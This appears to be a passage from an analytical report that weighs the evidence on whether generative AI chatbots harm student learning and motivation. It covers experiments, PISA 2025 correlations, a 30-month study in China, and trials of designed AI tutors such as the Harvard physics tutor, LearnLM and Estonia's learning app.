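Some experiments have measured motivation or persistence directly. In *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran four online experiments in which 3,562 people did office tasks such as drafting an email or writing a performance review. Participants who used ChatGPT for the first task and then did the second alone reported an 11% fall in intrinsic motivation and a 20% rise in boredom, according to Fortune (2025).

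This is evidence of cause and effect, and it concerns motivation and enjoyment more than thinking. However, the participants were not trying to learn anything. The effect may also be brief. Writing an email alone may feel dull by comparison just after a chatbot has written one for you, but that feeling might be gone by the next morning.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured behaviour by giving adults in the United States a series of problems with a "skip" button. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the solution by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Pay did not depend on the answers, and there was no penalty for mistakes. The table gives the results for those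 last three problems.

| Experiment | People | Skipped (after AI / never had AI) | Solved (after AI / never had AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 20% / 11% | 57% / 74% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 10% / 7% | 71% / 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 8% / 1% | 76% / 89% |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the first experiment. They excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with AI could pass that test by copying. The AI group lost 6 of its 191 members and the control group lost 43 of 163, so the control group had lost many of its weakest members. The second experiment fixed this with an unaided pretest, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.24). The difference was significant for reading. Averaging the second and third experiments, with more weight on the more precise one, gives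 a small effect size of about 0.17.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers. They skipped 13% of the final problems, compared with 5% for those who had asked for hints or clarifications. The two subgroups had scored about the same on the pretest, but participants chose how to use the AI, and those who wanted to finish quickly had reason both to ask for answers and to skip problems.

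Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence "independent of ability", since a wrong guess carried no penalty. That claim seems too strong. The control group had just worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems unaided, so the last three should have looked more familiar to them. Someone who has no idea how to start may press "skip" without having lost any motivation. Losing the AI may also have annoyed people. In the second experiment the control group lost a sidebar too, but it contained only solutions they had already seen, so they had little reason to miss it.

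The researchers offer two explanations. Seeing problems solved in seconds may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels like more effort. People who never work alone also don't find out what they can do. Either explanation would make offloading self-reinforcing, and the OECD's claim that a shortcut can become a habit depends on this. The experiments lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately, so they can't show whether such a habit forms.

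*How Students Use AI Feedback Matters (2025)*, an experiment in school physics, found that loss of autonomy varied by student. Autonomy fell by 0.38 standard deviations among lower achievers who could get AI help whenever they liked. If this holds elsewhere, average results could hide harm to the students who most need to practise.

### Less time on problems AI can answer

Time spent on a task is a rough measure of effort that researchers can collect without asking anyone. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), the ten-year analysis of usage records mentioned earlier, compared two kinds of problem in ALEKS, an adaptive mathematics tutor. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot, but for a graph problem they have to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen.

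After ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 2.8% a quarter relative to graph problems, or 26.9% over eleven quarters. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change in fifth grade. On a separate college placement test, students also sped up on word problems, but only when unsupervised. If they had simply become more efficient, they should have been faster under supervision too.

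This is good evidence that students put less work into problems a chatbot can do. An average can't show how many students put in less work, because a minority who pasted in nearly everything could produce the same fall as a majority who did it occasionally.

The time students spent on graph problems stayed stable, even though they often worked unsupervised, which is evidence against a wider loss of stamina. The OECD's *How to effectively use generative AI in education* (2026) warned about perseverance and sustained attention, and implies that the damage could spread to other work. Students instead seem to have saved effort where a chatbot made that easy and carried on as before elsewhere. Time is a crude measure, though. Students who had become weaker at mathematics might have needed longer on graphs, so a stable time could hide a loss of patience.

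The evidence that chatbots cause disengagement is much weaker than the evidence that they improve performance. There is fairly strong evidence that students put less effort into work they can hand over, and early evidence that people give up slightly sooner just after losing access to an AI assistant. There is little evidence that ordinary chatbot use makes students want to learn less, and some of the studies the OECD cites found higher motivation with AI.

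## From short experiments to lasting harm

The experiments behind the OECD's warning were brief. The Turkish students sat each exam in the same 90-minute session as their practice, and the students in Fan and colleagues' experiment could use ChatGPT for an hour. Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal acknowledged that most results came from very short interventions, yet the OECD warned of weaker skills "in the long run". In *GenAI for human skill development and assessment*, a March 2026 talk at the OECD's online conference on the report, Gašević (2026) said that the field still needed robust research on long-term implications.

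A student who learns less from one assignment has lost very little. The loss becomes serious only if the student keeps handing over work, doesn't find a better way to use the chatbot, and doesn't make up the lost ground later. A simple model shows how much depends on these conditions:

$$G_{t+1} = (1-c)\,G_t + u\,d$$

Here *G* is the gap, in test points, between what a student knows in week *t* and what the same student would have known without the chatbot. The student hands over a share *u* of the work to the chatbot, and would lose *d* points in a week by handing over all of it. Each week the student closes a share *c* of the existing gap.

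Suppose a student hands half the work to a chatbot and *d* is 2, so each week adds one point to the gap. If the student never catches up (*c* = 0), the gap reaches 36 points after a 36-week school year. If the student closes a quarter of the gap each week (*c* = 0.25), it never exceeds 4 points. The gap could also grow by itself, since a student who never understood fractions will get less out of algebra lessons.

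Short experiments can at best estimate *d*. To tell whether the harm lasts, researchers also need to know how students use chatbots over months and whether they catch up.

### How long the experiments last

In a November 2026 review, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University found that 52 of the 1,686 papers in their repository on AI in education met their standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. Of the 868 papers added since the previous review, 201 used randomised trials or quasi-experiments to test cause and effect, but only 32 passed the screening, which a language model began and researchers finished. The repository consists mainly of preprints, so the reviewers may have missed some journal articles.

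They concluded that the evidence does not yet show whether AI can produce long-term learning gains. Some American studies found that gains had lasted, but the follow-up tests came only three days to a week later. The lack of long-term evidence is as much a problem for people who promise lasting benefits as for those who warn of lasting harm. The earlier edition, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), gave a single 20-minute experiment as an example of the constrained conditions in much of the research.

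One of the longest follow-ups is in a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025) with business undergraduates in Brazil. Students who could use ChatGPT freely to study AI concepts finished a presentation faster, but scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test about six weeks later, an effect size of 0.68. *The word permanent isn't in the paper* (2026), a blog post about the trial, reports that a tweet combined this result with another study's to claim that the harm "doesn't reverse". The post calls the trial clean but argues that it can't support that claim.

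Barcaui waited longer than most researchers before testing students, so the result is better evidence about retention than the Turkish exam. But the students who used ChatGPT may simply have forgotten more of the one topic they had studied six weeks earlier. To show that their ability to learn had suffered, a researcher would have to teach both groups something new without AI and see whether the former ChatGPT users learned it more slowly.

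### PISA 2025

The PISA results of September 2026 cover ordinary chatbot use by far more students, though at only one point in time. More than 760,000 15-year-olds in 91 countries and economies took part. The OECD asked them how often they used chatbots to summarise a text they had to read, do preliminary research on a new topic, draft texts for writing assignments, or "to help me learn", with answers ranging from never or almost never to every day or almost every day. *Student school life and beyond*, the chapter that covers AI, reports that 14% of students in OECD countries had never or almost never used a chatbot for any of these purposes.

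Newspapers focused on the scores for writing assignments. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that students who used AI daily to draft texts averaged 481 in science, against 509 for those who never or almost never did. In *PISA 2025*, a commentary published with the results, Schleicher (2026) put the typical gap between non-users and users at about 20 points, which the OECD treats as roughly a year of learning. The table shows how much the comparisons vary and which ones account for students' socio-economic background.

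| Comparison of science scores | Difference | Adjusted for background? |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use for drafting texts, compared with never | 28 points lower | Yes |
| Weekly use "to help me learn", compared with never | Similar | Yes |
| Use for specific tasks, compared with non-use | About 20 points lower | Not stated |
| Weekly or daily drafting in Canada and New Zealand | 29 and 36 points lower | Not stated |
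| Weekly or daily drafting in Macao and Thailand | 21 and 24 points higher | Not stated |
| Daily users whose lessons regularly had them assess AI output, compared with other daily users | 13 points higher | Not stated |

PISA's scale originally had a standard deviation of 100 points, so the 28-point gap is an effect size of a little under 0.3. The Star described the gap as "a year and a half of teaching", which sounds much larger. The newspaper also reported that weekly users who wanted help with learning outperformed everyone, including non-users, but the OECD calls those two groups' scores similar.

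The result about assessing AI output is encouraging but weak. About six in ten students said that teachers had asked them to judge the quality of AI-generated information, and students from richer families were more likely to say so. In a footnote, the OECD reports that, across students in general, these tasks had no association with science scores after adjusting for student and school background, although tasks that involved judging online information in general had a positive one. This comparison provides little evidence that teaching students to check a chatbot's answers raises science scores, though schools may have other good reasons to teach it.

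### Why the gap does not settle the cause

Family background can't easily explain the low scores of daily users. Frequent AI users tended to come from more advantaged families, whose children usually score higher, so adjusting for background should, if anything, widen the gap.

Earlier achievement is a more serious problem. PISA tested each student once, so the OECD could not compare students who had been equally good at science before they started using chatbots. A 15-year-old who has struggled since primary school has more reason to ask a chatbot for help every day, and would probably have scored below average anyway. Heavy chatbot use may also go with other habits linked to lower scores. Students who spent more than an hour a day at school using digital devices for leisure scored lower in science, and some of them may have been heavy chatbot users.

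The scores of occasional users suggest that differences of this kind matter. Students who used AI only once or twice a year for summaries or research scored lower than those who used it between once a month and twice a week, and they tended to score lower than non-users. Using AI twice a year is unlikely to have noticeably harmed their science scores. If chatbots did harm in proportion to use, these students should have scored almost the same as non-users and better than weekly users.

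The 28-point gap is in science, although handing essay drafts to a chatbot should harm writing most. Students who do this may also hand over their science homework, or they may find reading and writing difficult and so struggle with any long test question. In Macao and Thailand, students who regularly used chatbots for drafts did better than their classmates, which also suggests that it matters who uses chatbots and how.

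Daily users reported more curiosity than less frequent users, whichever task they used AI for. This counts against the idea that heavy use makes students lose interest in learning, though curious students may have been keener to try a new tool.

PISA scores were falling long before students had chatbots, so chatbots may have made the decline worse but can't have started it. Average reading scores in OECD countries fell by 28 points in the decade to 2025, and Schleicher reports that tests of 9- and 10-year-olds in 2016 and 2021 had already foreshadowed most of the falls in reading.

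### The OECD's caution and Schleicher's remarks

The OECD wrote in the chapter that the relationships "do not necessarily imply a negative impact of AI use" on science performance, and suggested that they may reflect who adopts AI and how they use it. It was firmer in its press release (OECD, 2026), where it said PISA showed that AI should be used with care, for defined purposes and in moderation. Because the survey can't establish cause, it can't really show this, even if the advice is sensible.

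Schleicher made stronger statements. According to The Star, he wrote that where technology short-circuits the struggle of learning, "it will undercut students' development". The claim is conditional, but he presents the harm as certain if the condition is met. In the commentary, he also compared the arrival of AI in schools to giving millions of children a vaccine without clinical trials, but accepted that struggling students may be more likely to rely on AI and called the PISA data "at best" a mixed bag.

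The vaccine comparison is a good argument for running trials before schools buy a tool. PISA can't replace those trials, just as comparing the health of people who did and didn't choose to take a vaccine can't replace a vaccine trial.

### One county in China, over 30 months

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) comes much closer to testing the OECD's long-run claim. It uses exam and homework records for 26,811 students aged roughly 12 to 18 in a county in central China, covering up to 30 months between September 2022 and June 2025. In June 2025 the local education bureau asked students when they had first used generative AI, and about 80% had used it by then. Students chose their own tools, mostly general-purpose chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

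The researchers compared how each group of new users changed with how students who never used AI changed over the same months. This method is called difference-in-differences. For students who started in month *g*, the estimated effect in a later month *t* is:

$$\text{effect}_{g,t} = (\bar{Y}_{g,t} - \bar{Y}_{g,g-1}) - (\bar{Y}_{\text{never},t} - \bar{Y}_{\text{never},g-1})$$

The first bracket is the change in the new users' average score since the month before they started, and the second is the change over the same period among students who never started. If new users fell by 15 points while the others fell by 2, the estimated effect would be −13 points. Unlike PISA, this method accounts for users who were already weaker before they started. The estimate can still be wrong if something else happened to the new users around the time they started using AI.

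| Outcome | Estimated effect | Time since first use |
|---|---|---|
| Homework scores | 18% higher | 6 to 10 months |
| Time per homework assignment | 19 minutes shorter, from about 64 | 6 to 10 months |
| Monthly closed-book exams | 20% lower | 6 to 10 months |
| High-school entrance exam | 24% lower | 2 years or more |
| College entrance exam | 18% lower | 2 years or more |

Students who later used AI and students who never did had almost identical scores beforehand, and the scores moved in parallel. The monthly exam loss was small at first and grew for about six months. It was also larger among heavier users, at 5% for students who reported up to an hour of use a week and 30% for those who reported five hours or more. Sudden illness or family trouble probably can't explain falls of this size, because only five students lost as much in six months without using AI.

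Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished their homework in under 50 minutes, faster than almost any non-user. These students got high homework marks and very low exam marks. Other users spent as long on homework as non-users and did about as well in the exams, although their better homework marks suggest that they used AI too. Students chose how to work, so this doesn't prove that spending more time would have improved the faster students' exam marks, but it fits the OECD's claim that the harm comes from avoiding effort.

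The World Bank blog post *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* suggests that losses like these could far exceed the gains from controlled uses of AI. That would follow if the estimates were right and applied elsewhere, but there are reasons to doubt both.

The losses are very large. Strömberg and colleagues compare their 20% with the 17% in the Turkish trial, but the effect sizes differ far more than the percentages. The Turkish loss was an effect size of 0.19, which would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 42nd percentile. The Chinese loss was 1.4, which would move the student to about the 8th. Part of the difference arises because average marks across seven to nine subjects vary less between students than marks in one subject. In mathematics alone, the Chinese effect size was 0.84, still more than four times the Turkish one.

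Homework time fell by only 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, or 5% to 6% of all the time students spent studying. The researchers accept that this drop seems too small to explain the exam results. They suggest that students who hand over weekend homework to AI probably hand over other work as well, and that they may learn less in lessons when they haven't practised.

If most teenagers who use chatbots suffered such losses, PISA scores should have fallen much more than they did. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI had lowered the whole county's average exam score by 9.9% by June 2025. That is about a third of the standard deviation of marks within a subject, or very roughly 35 PISA points. Between 2022 and 2025, average scores in OECD countries fell by 3 points in science, 9 in mathematics and 14 in reading, although most students were using chatbots by 2025. PISA tests different skills, and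 many students outside this county may use AI less intensively, but the county's experience still can't be typical of OECD countries.

The dates of first use are also uncertain. Students reported them from memory, in some cases more than two years later. Teachers told them to look up when they had registered with the tool, but nobody checked whether they did. If students had given dates that were too late, they would have started falling behind before those dates, and the records show no sign of that. This may mean that the dates were accurate, but teenagers' recollections rarely produce such a clean break. A repeat of the study with dates taken from the tools' own records would be much more convincing.

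### Whether the loss builds up or shrinks

The entrance exams matter most for the OECD's claim because they cover several years of material. Strömberg and colleagues conclude that losses on these exams build up over about two years, and that short studies therefore underestimate the harm. But students sat the exams only once after adopting AI, in June 2025, so the researchers couldn't measure the loss growing in the same students. They compared students who had started using AI two years earlier with students who had started recently.

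Very few students in the county were using generative AI by June 2023, when China had banned ChatGPT and Doubao had not yet launched. Stronger students tended to start earlier, and they also lost more. Some of the damage that seems to build up over time may therefore be a difference between early and late users. The average entrance-exam loss across all users was 7%.

The monthly exams provide evidence that students adapt. Five months after first use, the loss was about 25% for students tested in early 2023 and about 16% for those tested in June 2025. The loss shrank in much the same way among students who had started in October 2022, even though they had been using AI for longer. Either the students had found better ways to use it or their teachers had changed something. In the model above, *u* or *d* had fallen, or *c* had risen, but the remaining loss was still large.

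The ALEKS records, in which students spent less time on word problems after ChatGPT's release, also cover several years of use. According to the education think tank FutureEd, the share of word problems that students answered correctly on supervised placement tests fell from about 80% to 60%. Scores on graph problems, which are harder to paste into a chatbot, did not fall, so a general decline in mathematics after the pandemic is a poor explanation for the drop.

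The size of that fall is less clear. FutureEd also describes it as a cut of about 25% in the odds of a correct answer, but a fall from 80% to 60% would cut the odds by more than 60%. The fall is still informative because a placement test measures what students have kept from earlier study. Their steady results on graph problems suggest that they lost particular skills they no longer practised, which is a narrower harm than a general decline in the ability to learn.

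None of these studies shows whether students catch up after they stop relying on a chatbot. The Chinese users mostly kept using AI, and PISA has no earlier scores for its students. People relearn forgotten algebra when a course requires it, so a loss at 16 need not last until 30. But even a temporary loss can matter if it comes just before an important exam. In China, the college entrance exam alone decides who gets into which college, so a student who falls behind classmates just before it may lose a place and be unable to regain it by studying later.

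Researchers could test this by randomly giving some classes a chatbot for a school year, then taking it away and following everyone through the next year's course. Trials on this scale are possible. The newsletter Forked Lightning describes an 18-month experiment in India in which Mindspark, an adaptive learning program, raised scores by about 0.2 standard deviations. A first experiment, with less than a tenth as many students, had found an effect more than twice as large, so even a well-run early trial may poorly predict the size of a tool's effect once many more students use it.

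## General-purpose chatbots and tools designed for learning

Mindspark, the program in the Indian experiment, works out what each pupil can already do and sets problems at that level. Its developers built it for teaching long before ChatGPT appeared. The OECD's fifth premise is that generative AI can also preserve the effort of learning if the tool is designed, or its use planned, for that purpose. On its web page, the OECD wrote that generative AI could turn "rigidly scripted digital tutors" into agents that can question students and change strategy. It advised governments to encourage developers to build such tools.

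### What the designer adds

In the overview, the OECD asked that any educational tool produce safe, age-appropriate content, protect students' data, be transparent and limit bias as far as possible. It also asked that the tool help teachers teach better or students learn more, since a tool could meet the other requirements without teaching anything.

The easiest way to adapt a general-purpose model for teaching is to give it standing instructions, as Bastani and colleagues did for their tutor version. The instructions don't change the model, so a persistent student can sometimes still get the answer out of it.

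Fine-tuning changes the model through further training. A model trained on transcripts of skilled teaching, for example, becomes more likely to respond to a mistake with a hint than with a correction. The OECD's example is Tutor CoPilot, a version of GPT-4 that Stanford researchers designed using observations of how good teachers give feedback. It suggests replies for human tutors, who decide what to say to the pupil.

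Adding curriculum content addresses a different weakness, which is that a chatbot may explain a method correctly but use notation the class has never seen. With retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a chosen collection, such as the course textbook, and adds relevant passages to the student's question before the model replies. England's Department for Education keeps curriculum guidance, lesson plans and anonymised pupil assessments in a "content store" that developers can use to train models.

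Teacher controls let someone who knows the class adjust the tool. With JeepyTA, the AI teaching assistant from Ryan Baker and colleagues, instructors can let answers go straight to students or first approve, edit or discard each one. In a Dutch prototype that looks like an ordinary chatbot to students, teachers can follow the conversations and set how often the chatbot makes things up, depending on how much critical thinking they want students to do.

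None of these features shows that students learn from a tool. The OECD reports that when students had JeepyTA's feedback on their essays, the share earning top grades rose from about 64% to 95%. That is a big gain in task performance, but the students had help with the graded essays.

### The parts of a tutoring system

Researchers usually divide an intelligent tutoring system into four parts. The table compares them with what a student gets from a plain chatbot.

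| Part | What it does | What a plain chatbot offers |
|---|---|---|
| Domain model | Holds the subject's facts, methods and common mistakes | Very broad knowledge, but not checked against the lesson |
| Learner model | Estimates what the student knows | The conversation so far, and perhaps saved notes about the user |
| Tutor model | Chooses the next problem, hint or question | A general tendency to answer what the user asked |
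| Interface | Gives the student somewhere to work | A text box that accepts any question |

The chatbot mainly lacks the learner and tutor models. A common kind of learner model, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed in the 1990s, keeps a probability *p* that the student has mastered each skill. After a correct answer, the system updates it like this:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p\,(1-s)}{p\,(1-s) + (1-p)\,g}$$

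Here *s* is the chance that a student who has the skill slips up, and *g* is the chance that a student without it guesses correctly. Suppose the system estimates the chance that a student can expand brackets at 0.4, with *s* at 0.1 and *g* at 0.2. One correct answer raises the estimate to 0.75, and a wrong answer lowers it to about 0.08. The system then raises the estimate slightly to account for what the student may have learned from the attempt. Many systems keep setting problems on a skill until the estimate passes 0.95.

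A plain chatbot keeps no such estimate. It may well respond to mistakes a student makes in the conversation, but nothing makes it test whether a student who types "got it" has understood. The OECD notes that developers can add memory so that a tutor builds a profile of the learner, but a saved note that a student "finds fractions hard" is much vaguer than a probability for each skill that changes with every answer.

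The formula also shows how a chatbot in another browser tab can undermine a tutoring system. If the student can paste the problem into it, *g* might rise from 0.2 to 0.9. A correct answer then leaves the estimate at 0.4, because a student without the skill is as likely to get the problem right as one who has it. A system that still assumes *g* is 0.2 will move the student on to harder work too soon.

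Large language models improve on the older systems in the other two parts. Rule-based tutors struggled with answers and questions their designers had not expected. They were also expensive to build, and were commonly estimated to need 200 or more hours of development for each hour of teaching. A language model can discuss almost any school topic in ordinary sentences from the start, which is why developers want to combine it with the parts it lacks.

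### One equation, two kinds of help

The OECD's main example of such a combination is Socratic Playground, a tutor that Xiangen Hu helped develop and describes in the book with a co-author. It leads students through a sequence of questions, and can rephrase a question or make it easier depending on the reply. The method, in which the questions serve as scaffolding, comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that teaching works best just beyond what a learner can do alone.

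Suppose Leila has to solve 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 for homework. She pastes it into a general-purpose chatbot, which expands the bracket to get 3x − 12 = 2x + 5, subtracts 2x from both sides, adds 12 and reports that x = 17. The chatbot explains each step clearly and offers to solve another equation. Leila copies out the working and finishes in less than a minute.

A Socratic tutor would start by asking Leila what she would do first to solve 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5. She writes 3x − 4 = 2x + 5, having multiplied the x by 3 but not the 4. Instead of correcting her, the tutor asks her to put x = 10 into 3(x − 4) and then into 3x − 4. She gets 18 and 26, so the two expressions can't be the same, and the tutor asks what the 3 outside the bracket should multiply. Leila changes her line to 3x − 12 = 2x + 5 and finds x = 17. The tutor then asks how she could check her answer without help. She puts 17 into both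 sides, gets 39 each time, and moves on to a similar equation with no hints.

In the second case Leila did the algebra, and the tutor supplied a well-chosen number. To do that, it had to recognise a common mistake, infer that she had trouble with brackets and not with collecting terms, and choose a test over an explanation. A full tutoring system has separate parts that do these jobs and record the results, whereas a language model working only from instructions has to do them all again each time from the text of the conversation.

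The questions take several minutes and don't suit every student. They would annoy Leila if she could already solve such equations and only wanted to check her answer. If she had never seen anyone expand a bracket, asking what she would do first might not help, and a worked solution would probably teach her more, as Sweller and Cooper's research on algebra beginners suggests. Withholding answers helps only students who are ready to find them, so a tutor needs a decent learner model to know when to do it.

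### The Harvard physics trial

The OECD's strongest evidence that students can learn from a generative AI tutor comes from an introductory physics course at Harvard. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with a class in which students worked through problems together and got feedback from the instructor. The trial included 194 students, according to the preprint, *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*.

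The researchers randomly divided the students into two groups and ran two lessons in consecutive weeks of autumn 2023, one on surface tension and one on fluid flow. In the first week, one group worked at home with the tutor while the other went to class, and in the second week they swapped. The swap made it less likely that the results were due to one group being better at physics. Students took a short test before and after each lesson.

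The tutor, PS2 Pal, ran on GPT-4. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, the tutor worked through the same activities as the class, and Kestin gave it the feedback notes prepared for the classroom. It was instructed to encourage students to think and try a problem before it revealed the answer. The researchers also supplied full solutions, so it did not have to solve the problems itself.

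| | Class | AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Median score before the lesson (everyone) | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Median score after the lesson | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Time on the material | 60 minutes | 49 minutes (median) |
| "I felt engaged" (out of 5) | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Motivation on difficult questions (out of 5) | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Measured from the common starting point, students gained more than twice as much with the tutor as in class, and most needed less time with the tutor. The OECD's chart gives a sample of 316, which is larger than the number of students because it counts test results from two lessons.

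The OECD book gives the effect size as 0.63 in one place and as 0.73 to 1.3 in another. Both figures come from Kestin and colleagues. They got 0.63 from a linear regression, which estimates the difference between the groups' average scores. They thought this was too low because many students with the tutor scored at or near the maximum, and the test could not measure how much more those students knew. They therefore also used quantile regression, which compares the groups at chosen points in the distribution of scores, such as the median, and is less sensitive to scores at the top. This gave 0.73 to 1.3, depending on the point. The 0.63 figure is better for comparison with other studies, since most of them also compare averages.

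In Kestin and colleagues' trial, the tutor beat active learning, which is a demanding comparison. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Scott Freeman and colleagues found that active learning raised university students' test scores by 0.47 standard deviations over lectures. Because the activities were the same in both conditions of the trial, the result is also a partial answer to Clark's objection about teaching media. The most likely explanations are that students with the tutor could go at their own pace and get feedback on their own mistakes, which one instructor can't offer to a full class.

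Students took the test right after the lesson, so the trial does not show that the tutor's advantage lasted. On its web page, the OECD credits educational tools with "sustained improvements", but this experiment can't support the word "sustained". Two lessons are also too few for the tutor's novelty to wear off. Speaking to KQED, Kestin cautioned against replacing in-person teaching.

The trial also had no group that used a plain chatbot. The researchers argue that unguided ChatGPT lets students finish assignments without thinking critically, but they did not test this. A plain chatbot might have done worse than the class or almost as well as PS2 Pal. The Harvard result is evidence that a carefully built tutor can beat a good class, but it does not test the OECD's contrast between two types of chatbot.

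### A chatbot that asks the questions

An experiment with VizChat, a chatbot that explains charts, tests that contrast more directly. Lixiang Yan, Dragan Gašević and colleagues (2025) asked 117 university students to interpret visualisations of learning data like those on a teacher's dashboard. One group had a passive chatbot that answered their questions. Another had a proactive version that asked guiding questions to lead them through the chart. A third group got guiding questions without AI.

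Students with the proactive chatbot understood the charts better than the other two groups, and they stayed ahead when they interpreted charts after the researchers removed the support. Both chatbots used generative AI, so the advantage must come from how the proactive one behaved. This is the clearest support for the OECD's claim about design. However, the finding is limited to reading charts in a laboratory, and one more task without the chatbot is weak evidence of how the students would do without it the following term.

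The passive chatbot did only about as well as the guiding questions alone. A school without the money for AI could print those questions on a worksheet. Combining a chatbot with the questions worked best, perhaps because students could answer the questions and find out immediately whether they had understood.

### Older tutors and newer doubts

Tutoring systems without generative AI have a long record. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Wenting Ma and colleagues found an average effect of 0.42 compared with a teacher instructing a whole class. James Kulik and J. D. Fletcher (2016) reviewed 50 evaluations and found a median effect of 0.66. A new AI tutor has to match these figures, and the Harvard tutor's 0.63 falls between them, close to the higher one.

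The higher figure depends heavily on the test. Kulik and Fletcher found a median effect of about 0.73 on tests that researchers or teachers wrote to fit the lessons, but only 0.13 on standardised tests. Students who used the tutor have an advantage on a test that closely follows its material, because they have practised that material. Kestin and colleagues also wrote their own tests, so the Harvard effect might be smaller on a general physics exam. The same caution applies to nearly every study of generative tutors, so it is risky to conclude that these tutors have caught up with the older systems.

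Conrad Borchers and Tianze Shou (2025) checked whether language models adapt to students as tutoring systems do. They took 75 real situations from such a system and asked three models, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3, what a tutor should do next. They then removed one piece of information at a time, such as the student's mistake or the skill the student was practising. If a model was adapting to the mistake, its advice should have changed when the mistake was removed.

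Across 1,350 replies, even the best model only marginally matched the adaptivity of a tutoring system. Only the larger Llama responded significantly to students' errors. GPT-4o followed instructions reliably, but its feedback was too direct, whereas effective tutors more often ask open questions to find out what a student knows. All three models are now old, and current ones would probably do better. But Borchers and Shou gave the models an accurate description of the student's state, which a student at home would hardly ever type in. Better models will still lack that information unless someone gives them a learner model to draw on.

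Khanmigo, the AI tutor that Khan Academy launched in 2023, is perhaps the best-known tool of this kind. It guides students with questions instead of giving direct answers. When the OECD published its report, schools had been buying Khanmigo for more than two years, but no published trial had tested whether students learned more with it. The closest large-scale evidence since then is the Chattanooga trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues, in which the tutor also avoided direct answers. The trial found a small benefit, far below the Harvard result, but this may be closer to what schools should expect when they add a tutor to practice software that already provides feedback and worked solutions.

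### Labels, study modes and the open door

An AI tool labelled "educational" can still do all of a student's work. The OECD's overview lists Gauth and Question AI as generative tutors, alongside Khanmigo and Socratic Playground. Gauth and Question AI are homework apps that let a student photograph a problem and get a worked solution, which is almost exactly what the OECD warns against in general-purpose chatbots.

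A tool that withholds answers may not improve learning either, as the exam results for the tutor version tested in Turkey showed. The OECD rightly concluded that the effect of educational tools on learning or teaching "should be evaluated as a minimal requirement for their adoption". Most schools that applied this rule strictly would have very few tools to choose from.

Since 2025, companies have made this distinction less clear by adding learning modes to their general-purpose chatbots. Anthropic introduced a learning mode for Claude in April of that year, OpenAI a study mode for ChatGPT in July, and Google a Guided Learning mode for Gemini in August. These modes ask questions, break explanations into steps and check understanding. OpenAI said that its study mode ran on custom instructions written with teachers and learning researchers, and that students could switch it on or off at any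 point in a conversation. A student can therefore switch a chatbot back and forth between the two categories in the OECD's table while working on a single homework problem.

Google and the British mathematics platform Eedi tested LearnLM, the model family behind Guided Learning, in a 2025 trial with 165 secondary-school students. When students made a mistake, some chatted with a human tutor and others got messages that LearnLM drafted and a human tutor approved. The tutors approved 76.4% of the drafts unchanged or with only a character or two altered. Students who had worked with LearnLM then solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those who had worked with human tutors alone.

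Solving a problem from a new topic is a demanding test, and it is encouraging that the drafts needed so little correction. But a gap of 5.5 points among so few students is imprecise, and the companies involved had an interest in the outcome. The more serious limit is that students used LearnLM inside a mathematics platform, with a tutor watching, and could not switch it back to a chatbot that gives answers. To find out whether a study mode helps in ordinary use, researchers would have to let students turn it off and include those who did in the results.

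A classroom trial can keep students on the tool they were assigned, but students at home can switch to another. The average benefit of offering a tutor is the average benefit to the students who use it multiplied by the share who do, and students who most want to avoid effort may stop using a tutor that requires it. Students who lack confidence, like the participants who asked for more answers in Maier and colleagues' experiment, might be the first to stop.

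### Estonia's learning app

Estonia is trying out a learning app that answers students' questions with questions. The government and private partners provide it to upper secondary students nationwide through the AI Leap programme. A student who asks about the chemical properties of metals might get the reply "What do you already know about this topic?", according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*. The e-Governance Academy, an Estonian foundation, describes the programme as an attempt to offer students something better than the chatbots they already use without guidance.

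The app is built on a general-purpose chatbot. GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* reports that it runs on ChatGPT Edu, which the education ministry, local university researchers and OpenAI adapted for Estonian schools. The app had reached nearly all of the country's 154 upper secondary schools.

Before the launch, ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation* reported that the developers had run into students' reluctance to use the app and a law that did not allow for it. The first trials were more promising. About 900 students tested the app between October and December 2025, and Apolitical, a network for public servants, reported that the students liked being asked questions instead of being given answers.

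The app became available to all students in late January 2026. By March, 7,700 of the programme's roughly 20,000 students had activated accounts. Just under half of those used the app each week, which is fewer than one in five students in the programme. In May, the education minister, Kristina Kallas, said that about half of the 20,000 were using the app, according to Fintech Baltic. The March and May figures may be consistent if many students joined in the spring, or if the minister counted anyone who had opened an account.

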